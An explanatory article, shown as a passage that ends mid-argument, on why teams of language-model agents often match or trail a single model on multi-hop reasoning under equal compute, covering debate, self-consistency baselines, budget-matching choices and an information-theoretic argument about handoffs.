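# Why teams of language-model agents can do worse than a single model on long multi-step reasoning

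## What a multi-agent framework is, and what it is compared with

A multi-agent framework is software that runs two or more language-model agents on one task and passes messages between them. One agent may write a plan, others may carry out its steps, and another may turn their results into an answer. Developers have built such teams to write software, solve mathematics problems, plan trips and analyse companies' finances. The natural comparison is with the same model working alone. On long problems whose steps depend on one another, the single model often does as well as the team or better.

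### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which continuations are likely. It produces one token, which is a word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at one time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as "memory-less functions", which means that the model can use the results of an earlier call only if they appear in the text of the next call.

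A chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. For example, if asked how many cars are in a car park after two join the three already there, the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" instead of only "5". The term goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which showed that prompting could get existing models to write such steps without retraining. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering without being prompted to. Some let the user limit its length.

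Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effect and adapts its behaviour. They divide such a system into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, calls tools and keeps track of state. Research on teams mostly uses "agent" more loosely, for any language model that runs with its own instructions and its own context, sometimes with tools. This includes a model that only writes text in a debate.

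A role is the part an agent's instructions assign it, such as planner, solver or critic. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) gives "You are an expert data scientist" as a typical instruction. The planner and critic in a team are often the same model with different prompts. A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and reviews what they return. An aggregator is an agent, or a simple rule such as a vote, that turns several outputs into one answer.

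*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single agent as one sequential loop controlled by one model, even if the model uses tools or criticises and revises its own draft. Two model calls that keep separate contexts and exchange drafts are a team. The distinction therefore depends on whether the reasoning stays in one context, not on the number of different jobs.

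### Why people expected teams to help

The early frameworks rested on plausible hopes that each agent could have instructions and tools suited to a single job, that a second agent could catch the first one's mistakes, and that several agents could search in parallel. Each agent could also work from a shorter context, which matters because long sessions fill the context window. Anthropic's guide to its coding assistant, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), describes how every file read and every abandoned idea stays in the context, slowing responses and raising costs. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about Anthropic's multi-agent research system, thought its main benefit was getting around a 200,000-token limit, since each sub-task has its own context. He also quoted Anthropic's account of early problems with the system, including agents that started 50 subagents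 for a simple query.

Multi-agent debate was among the first designs to attract wide attention. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of one model answer a question independently. The software then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's context and asked for an updated answer, a step it could repeat for further rounds. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% on short arithmetic expressions, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school mathematics. A majority vote without debate reached 69.0% and 81.0%. On the grade-school problems, debate therefore scored four points higher than voting alone, a difference about the size of the reported margins of error, and debate generated more text than voting.

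AutoGen and MetaGPT, both from August 2023, turned the idea into general software. In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons to expect conversation between agents to work: chat models can take in feedback, differently configured agents can combine their abilities, and models solve complex tasks better when the tasks are broken into simpler ones. The basic AutoGen team has an assistant that writes code and a "user proxy" that runs it and returns the result. In larger groups, a manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts each reply to the rest.

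MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) copies the division of labour in a software company, with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester working in sequence. The paper compares free conversation among agents to the telephone game, in which a message gets distorted as it passes from person to person. MetaGPT therefore requires each role to hand over a document in a fixed format. It solved 85.9% of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval, a record at the time.

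### What each agent receives

Frameworks differ most in which text each agent receives. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) includes the prompts for all five of its team designs, so readers can check this line by line.

Their main design is a planner with sequential workers. The planner receives the question and must break it into the fewest ordered steps without answering it. Each worker then receives the original question, the whole plan, its own instruction and the outputs of all earlier steps. It is told to think only about its own step and to report succinctly. The aggregator receives the question and the step outputs, and is explicitly told not to solve the question itself. Workers pass on only their outputs, not the reasoning behind them.

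MetaGPT also runs its agents in sequence, but more restrictively. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reran MetaGPT's original release as a baseline and described the sequence. The product manager turns the task description into a requirements document, the architect receives that document, the project manager reads the architect's design, and the engineer gets a task list. Each role acts only when certain kinds of message arrive from earlier roles. The original request remains in a shared pool of messages, but roles late in the sequence work mainly from what earlier roles produced.

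Parallel workers come in two versions. In the first, a planner splits the question into independent subtasks, and each worker receives the question and its own subtask but nothing from the other workers. In the second, there is no planner, and each worker receives the full question and a different role. Tran and Kiela use two solvers, a "fact extractor" that lists entities and constraints, and a "skeptic" that looks for pitfalls. In both versions, an aggregator combines the results.

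In a debate, each agent receives the other agents' answers and revises its own. In Tran and Kiela's version, the printed template for the critic has a slot for the opponent's answer but none for the question, although the call may include the question from the earlier exchange. A judge then receives the question and two candidate answers and picks one.

In an orchestrator-worker team, messages pass only between the orchestrator and each worker. The orchestrator divides the task, collects results and may start another round. Zhao and colleagues point out that the workers may need to consider only the orchestrator's instructions, so a worker can finish its job without receiving the user's question. Each added worker needs only one more two-way link, so ten workers need ten links, whereas ten debaters who all message one another need 45. Kim and colleagues also test a hybrid that adds some direct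 messages between workers.

In the loosest arrangement, independent agents each work on the task without hearing from the others, and communicate only once, at the end, when they send their outputs to an aggregator. Aggregators vary considerably. Tran and Kiela's picks the best candidate, while Kim and colleagues' joins the outputs without comparing them, because the experimenters wanted to measure the effect of parallel work separately from any error correction.

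### What counts as doing worse

A team underperforms a single agent if it answers fewer questions correctly, or if it answers equally many but uses more tokens. The second case is easy to overlook in a table of accuracies. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a debate framework on grade-school mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team scored 94.6% and the single agent 93.8%. The team wrote 2,743 tokens per problem on average, against 215 for the single agent, and took in 3,351 tokens, against 97.

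Systems can be compared by the money, time or text they use, and a team that works in parallel may finish sooner while using more money or text in total. For reasoning tasks, a common measure is the thinking-token budget, which limits the text a system may generate as intermediate reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. Tran and Kiela vary it from 100 tokens to 10,000 (roughly 7,000 English words). A matched comparison allows both sides the same amount of a stated resource. The choice of resource matters because matching on thinking tokens, for example, leaves out the text that a team rereads at every handoff.

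Researchers usually compare multi-agent frameworks with two baselines. The first is a single chain of thought, in which one call to a model can use the whole budget and the prompt tells the model to think step by step and then answer. The second is self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced. It samples several chains of thought from one model, with some randomness so that they differ, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In one of the paper's examples, two of three chains conclude that a woman earns $18 from selling eggs and the third reaches a different answer, so the method returns $18. With 40 samples per problem, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

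Voting works even for a model that is usually wrong, provided its errors are spread over many different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If no single wrong answer is as common as the correct one, a large enough vote will still find the correct one. If most of the errors are the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or names, so it is hard to apply to essays or long reports.

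Self-consistency is usually a harder baseline for a team to beat than a single chain of thought. It uses extra computation to sample several answers and takes a vote, with no communication between the samples. If a team beats a single chain of thought but loses to self-consistency, the result shows that extra computation helps, but not that the agents' messages do.

Many of the comparisons use multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Things Fall Apart* was born?" The first hop leads to Chinua Achebe, the second to Nigeria, and the third to Abuja. The second hop cannot start until the author's name is known, which is called sequential dependence. Tran and Kiela use two collections of such questions, FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue.

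### The clinic problem

An invented problem shows how a team can go wrong without making a calculation error. A clinic has 3 nurses with 14 appointments each a day for 5 days. Thirty patients cancel, and a third of them rebook and are seen that week. How many of the patients who cancelled were seen?

The answer is 10, a third of 30. The numbers of nurses, appointments and days don't affect it. A requirement is a condition that a correct answer must meet, and this question has two that matter. The answer must be a number of patients seen, and it must count only patients who had cancelled. A solver that loses the second requirement will compute the number of all patients seen. If every slot was booked by a different patient, that number is 3 × 14 × 5 − 30 + 10 = 190.

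Suppose a planner, two workers and an aggregator work on the problem. The planner's first step is to work out the number of appointments in the week. Its second is to adjust for cancellations and rebookings and report the number of patients seen. The second instruction omits the words "of the patients who cancelled", though the plan looks sensible and uses every figure in the text. The first worker returns 210. The second subtracts 30, takes a third of 30, adds 10 and returns "190 patients seen". The number 10 appears in its working but not in its short report. The aggregator, which has been told not to solve the question itself, receives 210 and 190 and returns 190. Repeating every calculation would not reveal the mistake.

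The second worker can notice the missing condition only if it receives the original question along with the orchestrator's instruction. Tran and Kiela repeat the question to each worker, which gives the second worker that chance even though it is told to think only about its own step.

This example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often teams fail in this way. A single model can also misread the question, and if it does so in most of its chains of thought, self-consistency will return 190 too. But when the single model writes its answer, its context still contains the question and all of its working, including the 10, whereas the aggregator has only the question and two numbers, neither of which is the answer.

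## Whether the single model still wins when both sides get equal resources

When a single model and a team get the same amount of computation for a reasoning question, the single model usually does as well or better. Its lead is often only a few percentage points, and it can disappear or reverse with a different model or a different way of measuring computation.

### Why unequal comparisons mislead

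Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 calls to a model. If experimenters compare their score with that of a single call, they can't tell whether any gain came from the messages or from the 14 extra calls. A matched comparison removes this ambiguity by giving both sides the same limit.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) works through an example with data from Choi and colleagues (2025), who tested debate on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A two-round debate among five agents averaged 71.5% accuracy, which was 4.5 points above a single run of the model (67.0%) but about three points below a majority vote over five independent answers (74.7%). The vote used the answers the debaters gave before exchanging any messages, so the messages required extra computation and lowered accuracy.

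The vote in this example used less computation than the debate, which strengthens the conclusion. If a baseline matches a team while using less computation, the team's messages have added nothing over the baseline. To show that the messages help, experimenters need to compare the team with a baseline that uses at least as much computation.

Qineng Wang and colleagues (2024) found that one agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best multi-agent discussion method. Smit and colleagues (2024), Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Yang and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated debate between agents. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, debate won only about a fifth of its comparisons in these studies with a baseline that also sampled several answers.

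### Equal limits on thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela's April 2026 experiment is the most direct test on questions that need a long chain of facts. They ran Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES and on the four-hop questions of MuSiQue. Each system had a limit of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question, which a team had to divide among its workers. In a sequential team with four steps, for example, each worker got a quarter of the limit.

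The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over the four models and two sets of questions. In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
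| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at every limit from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela had predicted this from an information-theoretic argument that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. The sequential team is the closest counterpart to a single chain of thought, since it also works through the question one step at a time. It trails the single agent by three to four points at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. The debate and parallel-role teams nearly catch up at the highest limits. At 100 tokens, four of the five teams score higher than the single agent.

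The averages hide large differences between models. With DeepSeek on MuSiQue, at 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 40.7% and the sequential team 32.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the scores were 68.0% and 67.0%. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in debate than alone at all six token limits. Excluding the 100-token test, the largest gap was at 5,000 tokens, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%.

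Part of that last gap was because the single agent stopped thinking early. Tran and Kiela also tried a longer prompt that told the single agent to list ambiguities in the question and weigh at least two interpretations before answering. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 5,000 tokens from 41.9% to 45.5%, a point and a half below debate. The same prompt mostly didn't help Qwen and DeepSeek.

Tran and Kiela then removed the limit and compared the single agent with the sequential team on five versions of Gemini. On four, the two systems scored within half a point of each other. The newest version, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a team. Stronger models scored higher in both setups, but the sequential team never outscored the single agent.

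### Equal limits, unequal use

The systems often used far fewer thinking tokens than their limit allowed. With Qwen3-30B on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, Tran and Kiela's single agent used 1,307 on average and scored 26.3%. Debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%, while parallel roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. The teams therefore used several times as many thinking tokens as the single agent in the near-ties at high limits. Comparing the systems by tokens used, rather than by limit, would favour the single agent more. At the 2,000-token limit, debate used 1,944 tokens and scored 23.2%, three points below the single agent's score with 1,307.

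The 100-token results have the opposite problem: with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the single agent used 84 tokens, while the five teams used between 219 and 406. On FRAMES, Gemini scored 36.8% alone and 65.4% in the sequential team, which accounts for much of the teams' lead in the table. On the two open-weight models, where the single agent and the sequential team both used almost exactly 100 tokens, the team's average lead shrinks from 7.4 points to about 2.

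The difference comes from how experimenters can enforce a limit. They can run open-weight models on their own machines and cut off the reasoning at a chosen token. They reach Gemini through Google's API, where they can only request a thinking budget. Google's documentation describes this budget as a guide that the model may exceed or fall short of.

The API's count of thinking tokens is also hard to interpret. With a requested budget of 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question by the API's count, but the visible reasoning contained only 251 words, or roughly 359 tokens. The rest may be reasoning that Google doesn't release. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 1,000, debate used fewer thinking tokens than the single agent by the API's count (661 against 816), but about twice as many by the length of the visible text (760 against 390). Tran and Kiela matched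 the requested budget because it was the only quantity they controlled.

The results from the open-weight models are therefore cleaner evidence, and the single agent's advantage is larger with those models. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 34.2% on Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with 29.1% for both the sequential team and debate.

### Automatic and ready-made teams

Tran and Kiela wrote their teams' prompts by hand, so a different design might have done better. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six frameworks that design the team automatically: DyLAN, MAS-Zero, ADAS, AFlow, MaAS and MAS-Orchestra. Some search for a good workflow on practice questions beforehand, and others assemble a team for each question. The baseline was self-consistency with five samples. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

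On most tests, the vote did as well as the teams or better, and it often cost much less. With GPT-5, it scored 87.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at a total cost of $46. MAS-Zero scored 86.8% and cost $637. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires research in a fixed collection of documents, the vote scored 83.9% for $67, and the best of the six teams scored 81.6% for $126.

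The paper's claim that automatic teams "consistently underperform" is stronger than its results support. On very difficult mathematics problems from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with the vote for $116 and 37.6% with MAS-Orchestra for $147. MAS-Zero reached 38.2% but cost $1,288. In a single run with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the science questions, DyLAN was more accurate than the vote (87.4% against 83.1%) and cost about a third less.

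The comparison also favours the baseline in two ways. It uses the best score for self-consistency across the frameworks' test runs, which tends to overstate its performance. The dollar figures also include the cost of searching for a workflow, which a developer could spread over many more questions by reusing the workflow.

Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined the teams the frameworks built. Of AFlow's 14 final workflows, seven ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is close to self-consistency. When DyLAN ran on GPT-5, its agents agreed immediately on more than 90% of questions. On the science questions, accuracy was 54.4% when every agent had the same general "assistant" role and 53.4% when agents had expert roles such as physicist and chemist. The baseline scores suggest that this comparison used GPT-4o. The roles and messages in these teams apparently added little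 to what repeated sampling would have achieved.

To test whether the choice of tasks explained the results, the researchers created one that should suit a team. Each of its 588 problems contains 30 days of share prices and a list of trades by two to six investors. The goal is to work out which investor could first, or last, have reached a profit target. Each investor's calculations are independent of the others', so agents can do them in parallel. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with the vote, and the two best automatic teams beat it by 4.3 and 6.0 points at around twice the cost. A team designed by hand scored 96.5% and cost $555, compared with $478 for the vote.

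In the hand-designed team, one agent extracts the structure of the problem, another finds the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the calculations. Ordinary Python code then passes the results along and picks the winner. The single model had no such code, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of several agents from the benefit of reliable software. With GPT-4o, the same design scored 22.6%, close to the vote's 22.1%, because the model kept making errors in retrieval and arithmetic.

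*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares six existing multi-agent workflows with a single tool-using agent. All seven systems ran on GPT-4.1 with the same tools, scoring and step limits. Across ten benchmarks with 3,302 tasks, each run three times, the single agent answered 76.65% correctly. EvoAgent, which generates its agents with an evolutionary algorithm, answered 79.70% correctly. The other five workflows (LLM-Debate, CAMEL, AutoGen, Jarvis and ChatEval) scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below the single agent. These figures come from the revised version of October 2026. The first version, from June, gave each benchmark equal weight and reported deficits of 2.56 to 11.29 points for five workflows.

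About two-thirds of EvoAgent's net lead came from BBH, a benchmark of varied reasoning puzzles. On AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that require long chains of dependent steps, the single agent solved 14 or 15 problems in each run. EvoAgent solved 10 to 12, debate 8 or 9, and ChatEval 1 or 2. But ChatEval beat the single agent by 22 points on IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions about its form.

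Fu and colleagues limited the steps in each run of the underlying agent, but a workflow could run that agent more than once. Based on their token counts, EvoAgent used about 27% more tokens overall than the single agent. The seven systems they compared did not include self-consistency, which samples several answers from one model and takes the most common, so some of EvoAgent's advantage may come from extra computation.

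The same paper reports a much stronger result for a team on the 165 GAIA questions, which typically require tools such as web search. A Claude Code workflow that created agents as it worked, and also used GPT-4.1, answered 66.67% correctly. The best of the six fixed or evolving teams, Jarvis, reached 46.67%, and the single agent reached 37.58%. The Claude Code workflow recorded 53,000 tokens per question, against 460,000 for the single agent. But it ran in different software with different execution limits, and Fu and colleagues don't report results for a single agent in that software. The better score could therefore come from the software, the team, or both. When they retested the original seven systems with Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9% and the best team 26.1%.

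### One model playing every role

Unlike a single chain of thought, a team follows a set of roles and steps and divides the text among separate contexts. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, separated these two features by having one agent play all the roles in turn. The software keeps a single conversation and adds each role's instructions to the end when the workflow calls for that role, so everything from earlier steps stays in the context. In the clinic problem, the model would still have the 10 in its context when it played the aggregator.

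They ran workflows from two automatic designers, AFlow and their own OneFlow, in both forms. With GPT-4o mini, OneFlow's workflows did as well or slightly better in one conversation on all six main benchmarks. Accuracy on MATH, for example, rose from 53.4% to 54.1%. AFlow's results were mixed. In one conversation, its score rose from 90.1% to 91.1% on HumanEval's programming tasks but fell from 55.6% to 53.8% on MATH. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions, which are scored with credit for partly correct answers, it fell from 72.1 to 68.4.

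Following a workflow often improved results. On MATH, a plain chain of thought scored 50.9%, lower than either workflow, whether one agent or several ran it. This suggests that the gain there came from the prescribed steps, which a single agent can also follow. On HotpotQA, AFlow's separate contexts may have helped, perhaps because each call included less irrelevant text. Xu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

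Keeping one conversation also saves money, because the computer can reuse stored calculations, called a KV cache, for text it has already processed. Separate agents with different prompts must reprocess much of the shared text. On HotpotQA, the estimated cost of AFlow's workflow fell from $1.44 to $0.53 when it ran in a single conversation. The estimates assume a perfect cache, since the researchers used GPT-4o mini through an API and couldn't control its cache.

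Because Qwen-3 8B is an open-weight model, the effect of running a workflow in one conversation instead of as separate calls could be measured directly. On HumanEval, AFlow's workflow scored 90.5% in one conversation and 86.8% as separate calls. The single conversation took in 42% more text per problem, but the average time was about the same, at 54 seconds against 55. Running OneFlow's much shorter workflow in one conversation raised its score by only 0.4 points and made it slightly slower.

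One agent can't fully imitate a team whose members are different models. Xu and colleagues tested one such team, which AFlow built from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored 85.5 on the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP. That was better than any workflow that used only GPT-4o mini, but a workflow that used only Claude scored 87.5. They regard this as a pilot, since a person might combine the models better than AFlow did.

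### How the result depends on what is equal

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison might match: thinking tokens, all tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and tool calls. Two systems that work differently can rarely be equal in all six, so an experimenter has to choose which to match, and that choice can determine which system wins.

Matching the number of calls, for example, ignores the messages that agents take in from one another. Suppose that *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and that from the second round on each agent takes in the others' latest answers. The debate then costs as many tokens as this number of independent samples:

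*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the messages between agents. With three agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, *r* is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 6 + 3 = 9 samples. Matching only the number of calls would give the single agent six samples.

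In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small language models debated for three rounds and beat a single agent by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics and 6.6 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote over nine samples. The two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents also processed each other's transcripts. With the same total number of tokens as debate, the vote could have used about 30 samples.

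Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted every token in his own experiment, which tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so the test rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one.

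*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for debate to do worse when messages count against the budget. It models an agent with a fixed number of tokens for everything it takes in and generates, so receiving *n* − 1 messages of length *m* leaves (*n* − 1)*m* fewer tokens for its own reasoning. In this model, self-consistency does at least as well as debate unless the messages raise the accuracy that an agent could reach with unlimited reasoning. Whether they do has to be tested experimentally. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave each method the same ceiling and found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

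Teams can outperform a single model when resources are measured by processing time. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) estimated how long a processor would need to do the arithmetic and move the model's weights in and out of memory. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and allowed each method up to about 20 times the computation of one chain of thought. Self-consistency reached 68.7% accuracy, debate 70.0% and a mixture of agents 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model propose answers, further layers of copies combine and improve them, and one more copy writes the final answer.

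This is the clearest result in favour of teams on a shared reasoning question. It conflicts with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, in which a mixture of agents fell 7.2 points below the accuracy expected from voting with the same number of tokens. The larger model may have made better use of other agents' answers. How resources are measured may also matter, since a processor can read many tokens of a message at once but has to generate a reply one token at a time. A count of all tokens treats the two alike, whereas an estimate of time gives less weight to the tokens read. The differences are also modest for a sample of 1,000 questions. A score near 70% has a margin of error of almost three points at that size, although the margin for a difference can be smaller when both methods answer the same questions.

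The time a user waits is a separate measure. A vote can generate all its samples at once, while debaters must wait for each round to end. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate took 1.6 times as long as the vote.

Some disagreements come from how studies set the budget. Tran and Kiela fix a total for the whole question, so each extra step leaves less for the others. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper about when teams help, instead matches the budget for each step. A plan with more steps may then use more in total, which removes one disadvantage of dividing a problem.

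Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, and Jwalapuram and colleagues. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single pass of the model, the lead disappeared when he replaced the single pass with a baseline that sampled several answers. On average, teams scored 5.1 points below such baselines, but only 1.2 points below baselines with a matched resource. Most of the matched comparisons came from Tran and Kiela. The evidence that teams need extra computation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose much accuracy. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages don't show how often published teams in general do worse.

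## The argument that passing messages can only lose information

Tran and Kiela used the Data Processing Inequality, a theorem of information theory, to predict that the single agent would win. The theorem implies that a message can't contain more information about the right answer than the text it came from. An ideal reader with unlimited time to reason would therefore do at least as well with the full context as with a team's messages. A language model might not, because it can overlook part of its context or run out of room to reason about it.

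### The argument step by step

Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that reach the team's final agent, which gives the team's answer. Tran and Kiela assume that the team writes its messages from the context alone, so *M* = *g*(*C*), where *g* stands for everything the earlier agents do. They also assume that the final agent relies on *M*, that the single agent uses *C* perfectly, and that the team and the single agent have the same thinking-token budget.

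Mutual information, written *I*(*Y*; *C*), is the amount by which reading *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The Data Processing Inequality is then:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, which is two bits of uncertainty. The context identifies the right one, so *I*(*Y*; *C*) is two bits. The message reveals only whether the answer is one of the first two or one of the last two, so *I*(*Y*; *M*) is one bit. The smallest achievable error rate is therefore 0 for someone who reads *C* and one half for someone who reads only *M* and has to guess between the two remaining answers.

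The same ordering holds for any question and any message, because anyone who has *C* can simulate the team. They can follow *g* to write *M*, then turn it into an answer by whatever method the team's last agent uses, so their error rate will equal the team's. The best method for someone with *C* is at least as good as this simulation, so the smallest achievable error from *C* can't be higher than from *M*. If the agents choose their words partly at random, as language models usually do, the simulator can do the same.

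The simulation is needed because mutual information alone doesn't determine the error rate. A different message could name the right answer half the time and be blank otherwise. It would also carry one bit on average, but its reader would be wrong only three-eighths of the time, because they would be wrong three-quarters of the time when the message is blank and never when it names the answer.

In a chain of agents where each one works only from the previous message, information lost at one step can't be recovered later. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies this to debate. If agents see only the previous round's outputs, their own outputs can contain no more information about the original evidence than those did.

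The Decoder's news summary, *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, put the argument under the heading "Every handoff loses information". That claim is stronger than the theorem, which allows the two sides to be equal. If the message in the example had contained only the right answer, it would have lost nothing that mattered, however long the context was.

### When later agents also have the question

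In Tran and Kiela's own sequential team, the workers and the aggregator all receive the original question. The final agent therefore doesn't depend on the messages alone. If the question, *Q*, is all the single agent has to start with, both sides have the same information about the answer:

*I*(*Y*; *Q*, *M*) = *I*(*Y*; *Q*)

An ideal reader in the aggregator's position could ignore the messages and solve the question from scratch. In the clinic problem, for example, the aggregator has the full question, which is enough to work out the correct answer, 10. It returns 190 because its instructions forbid it to solve the question. A theorem about information doesn't cover that failure.

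A model writes its chain of thought from the question, so the same inequality applies to it, and an ideal reader would learn nothing more about the answer from it. For such a reader, a single agent therefore gains no advantage from having all its reasoning in context while workers pass on only part of theirs. But writing out their reasoning helps real models a great deal. When Tran and Kiela raised the limit on thinking tokens from 100 to 2,000, a single DeepSeek agent's accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 29.4% to 41.8%.

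The sequential team's deficit of three to four points under equal budgets therefore can't come from a loss of information in the theorem's sense. A more likely cause is the loss of work already done. When a worker reports a result without its reasoning, the next agent must either trust the result or use part of its limited budget to redo the reasoning.

The inequality matters more when later agents never receive the question or the source documents, as can happen in an orchestrator-worker team. Even an ideal worker couldn't recover a condition that its instructions left out.

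### Information that the single agent lacks

The argument also assumes that everything in the messages comes from *C*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists situations where a team can escape the limit, including tasks that require separate contexts, external tools used in parallel, or code run in isolated environments. The formal reason, given in *The Reasoning Trap*, is that an agent that consults the evidence directly can't reduce the information available to the team, and adds to it if it finds something the earlier outputs left out.

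This exception is limited because a single agent can also search the web or run code. The results then become part of *C*, so the inequality applies again. The team keeps an advantage only if one agent can't obtain or hold all the material, for instance because the documents don't fit in its context window.

A team of different models can also add information, since each model learned different things in training. Suppose an author's birthplace is stored in one model's weights but not in another's. A message from the first model can give the second information that isn't in its context or its weights. Two copies of one model don't have this advantage. Their answers may differ because of random sampling, but the randomness contains no information about the question.

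When information starts out divided among agents, no single agent has *C*, and how much the team can know depends on the messages. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If they tell each other the types, they can work out whether the customer got the right one. If each reports only its own estimate of the chance of a match, both will report 50% whatever they have seen, and neither will learn anything from the other.

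Chu and Shen tested this with a fuller version of the task, in which a product had to meet several specifications. The team was right in 44 of 60 cases when software combined the agents' probability estimates, and in all 60 when the agents' messages passed on the specifications themselves. In a separate task with noisy sensors, they calculated how much information the estimates would discard and compared this with how much worse the predictions became. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures differed by at most about 0.03 bits in all nine settings. The inequality is therefore a good guide to performance when the evidence is available only through messages and the model makes few other mistakes.

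### Ideal readers and real models

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, divide the error of a planning system into two parts. If *H* is everything available when the system decides, its error rate is

*V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)

where *V*(*H*) is the smallest error that the information allows and *e*(*H*) is the extra error from using it badly. In their example, a coordinator assigns appointments to service providers. A reviewer who notices that the draft plan exceeds capacity reduces *e*, because the figures were already in the reports. A specialist who goes back to the records and finds a provider that the reports omitted can reduce *V*.

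The same division shows how far Tran and Kiela's argument reaches. Let *M* now include everything the team's final agent receives. The theorem guarantees that *V*(*C*) is no larger than *V*(*M*), but it puts no limit on *e*. The team wins if

*e*(*C*) − *e*(*M*) > *V*(*M*) − *V*(*C*)

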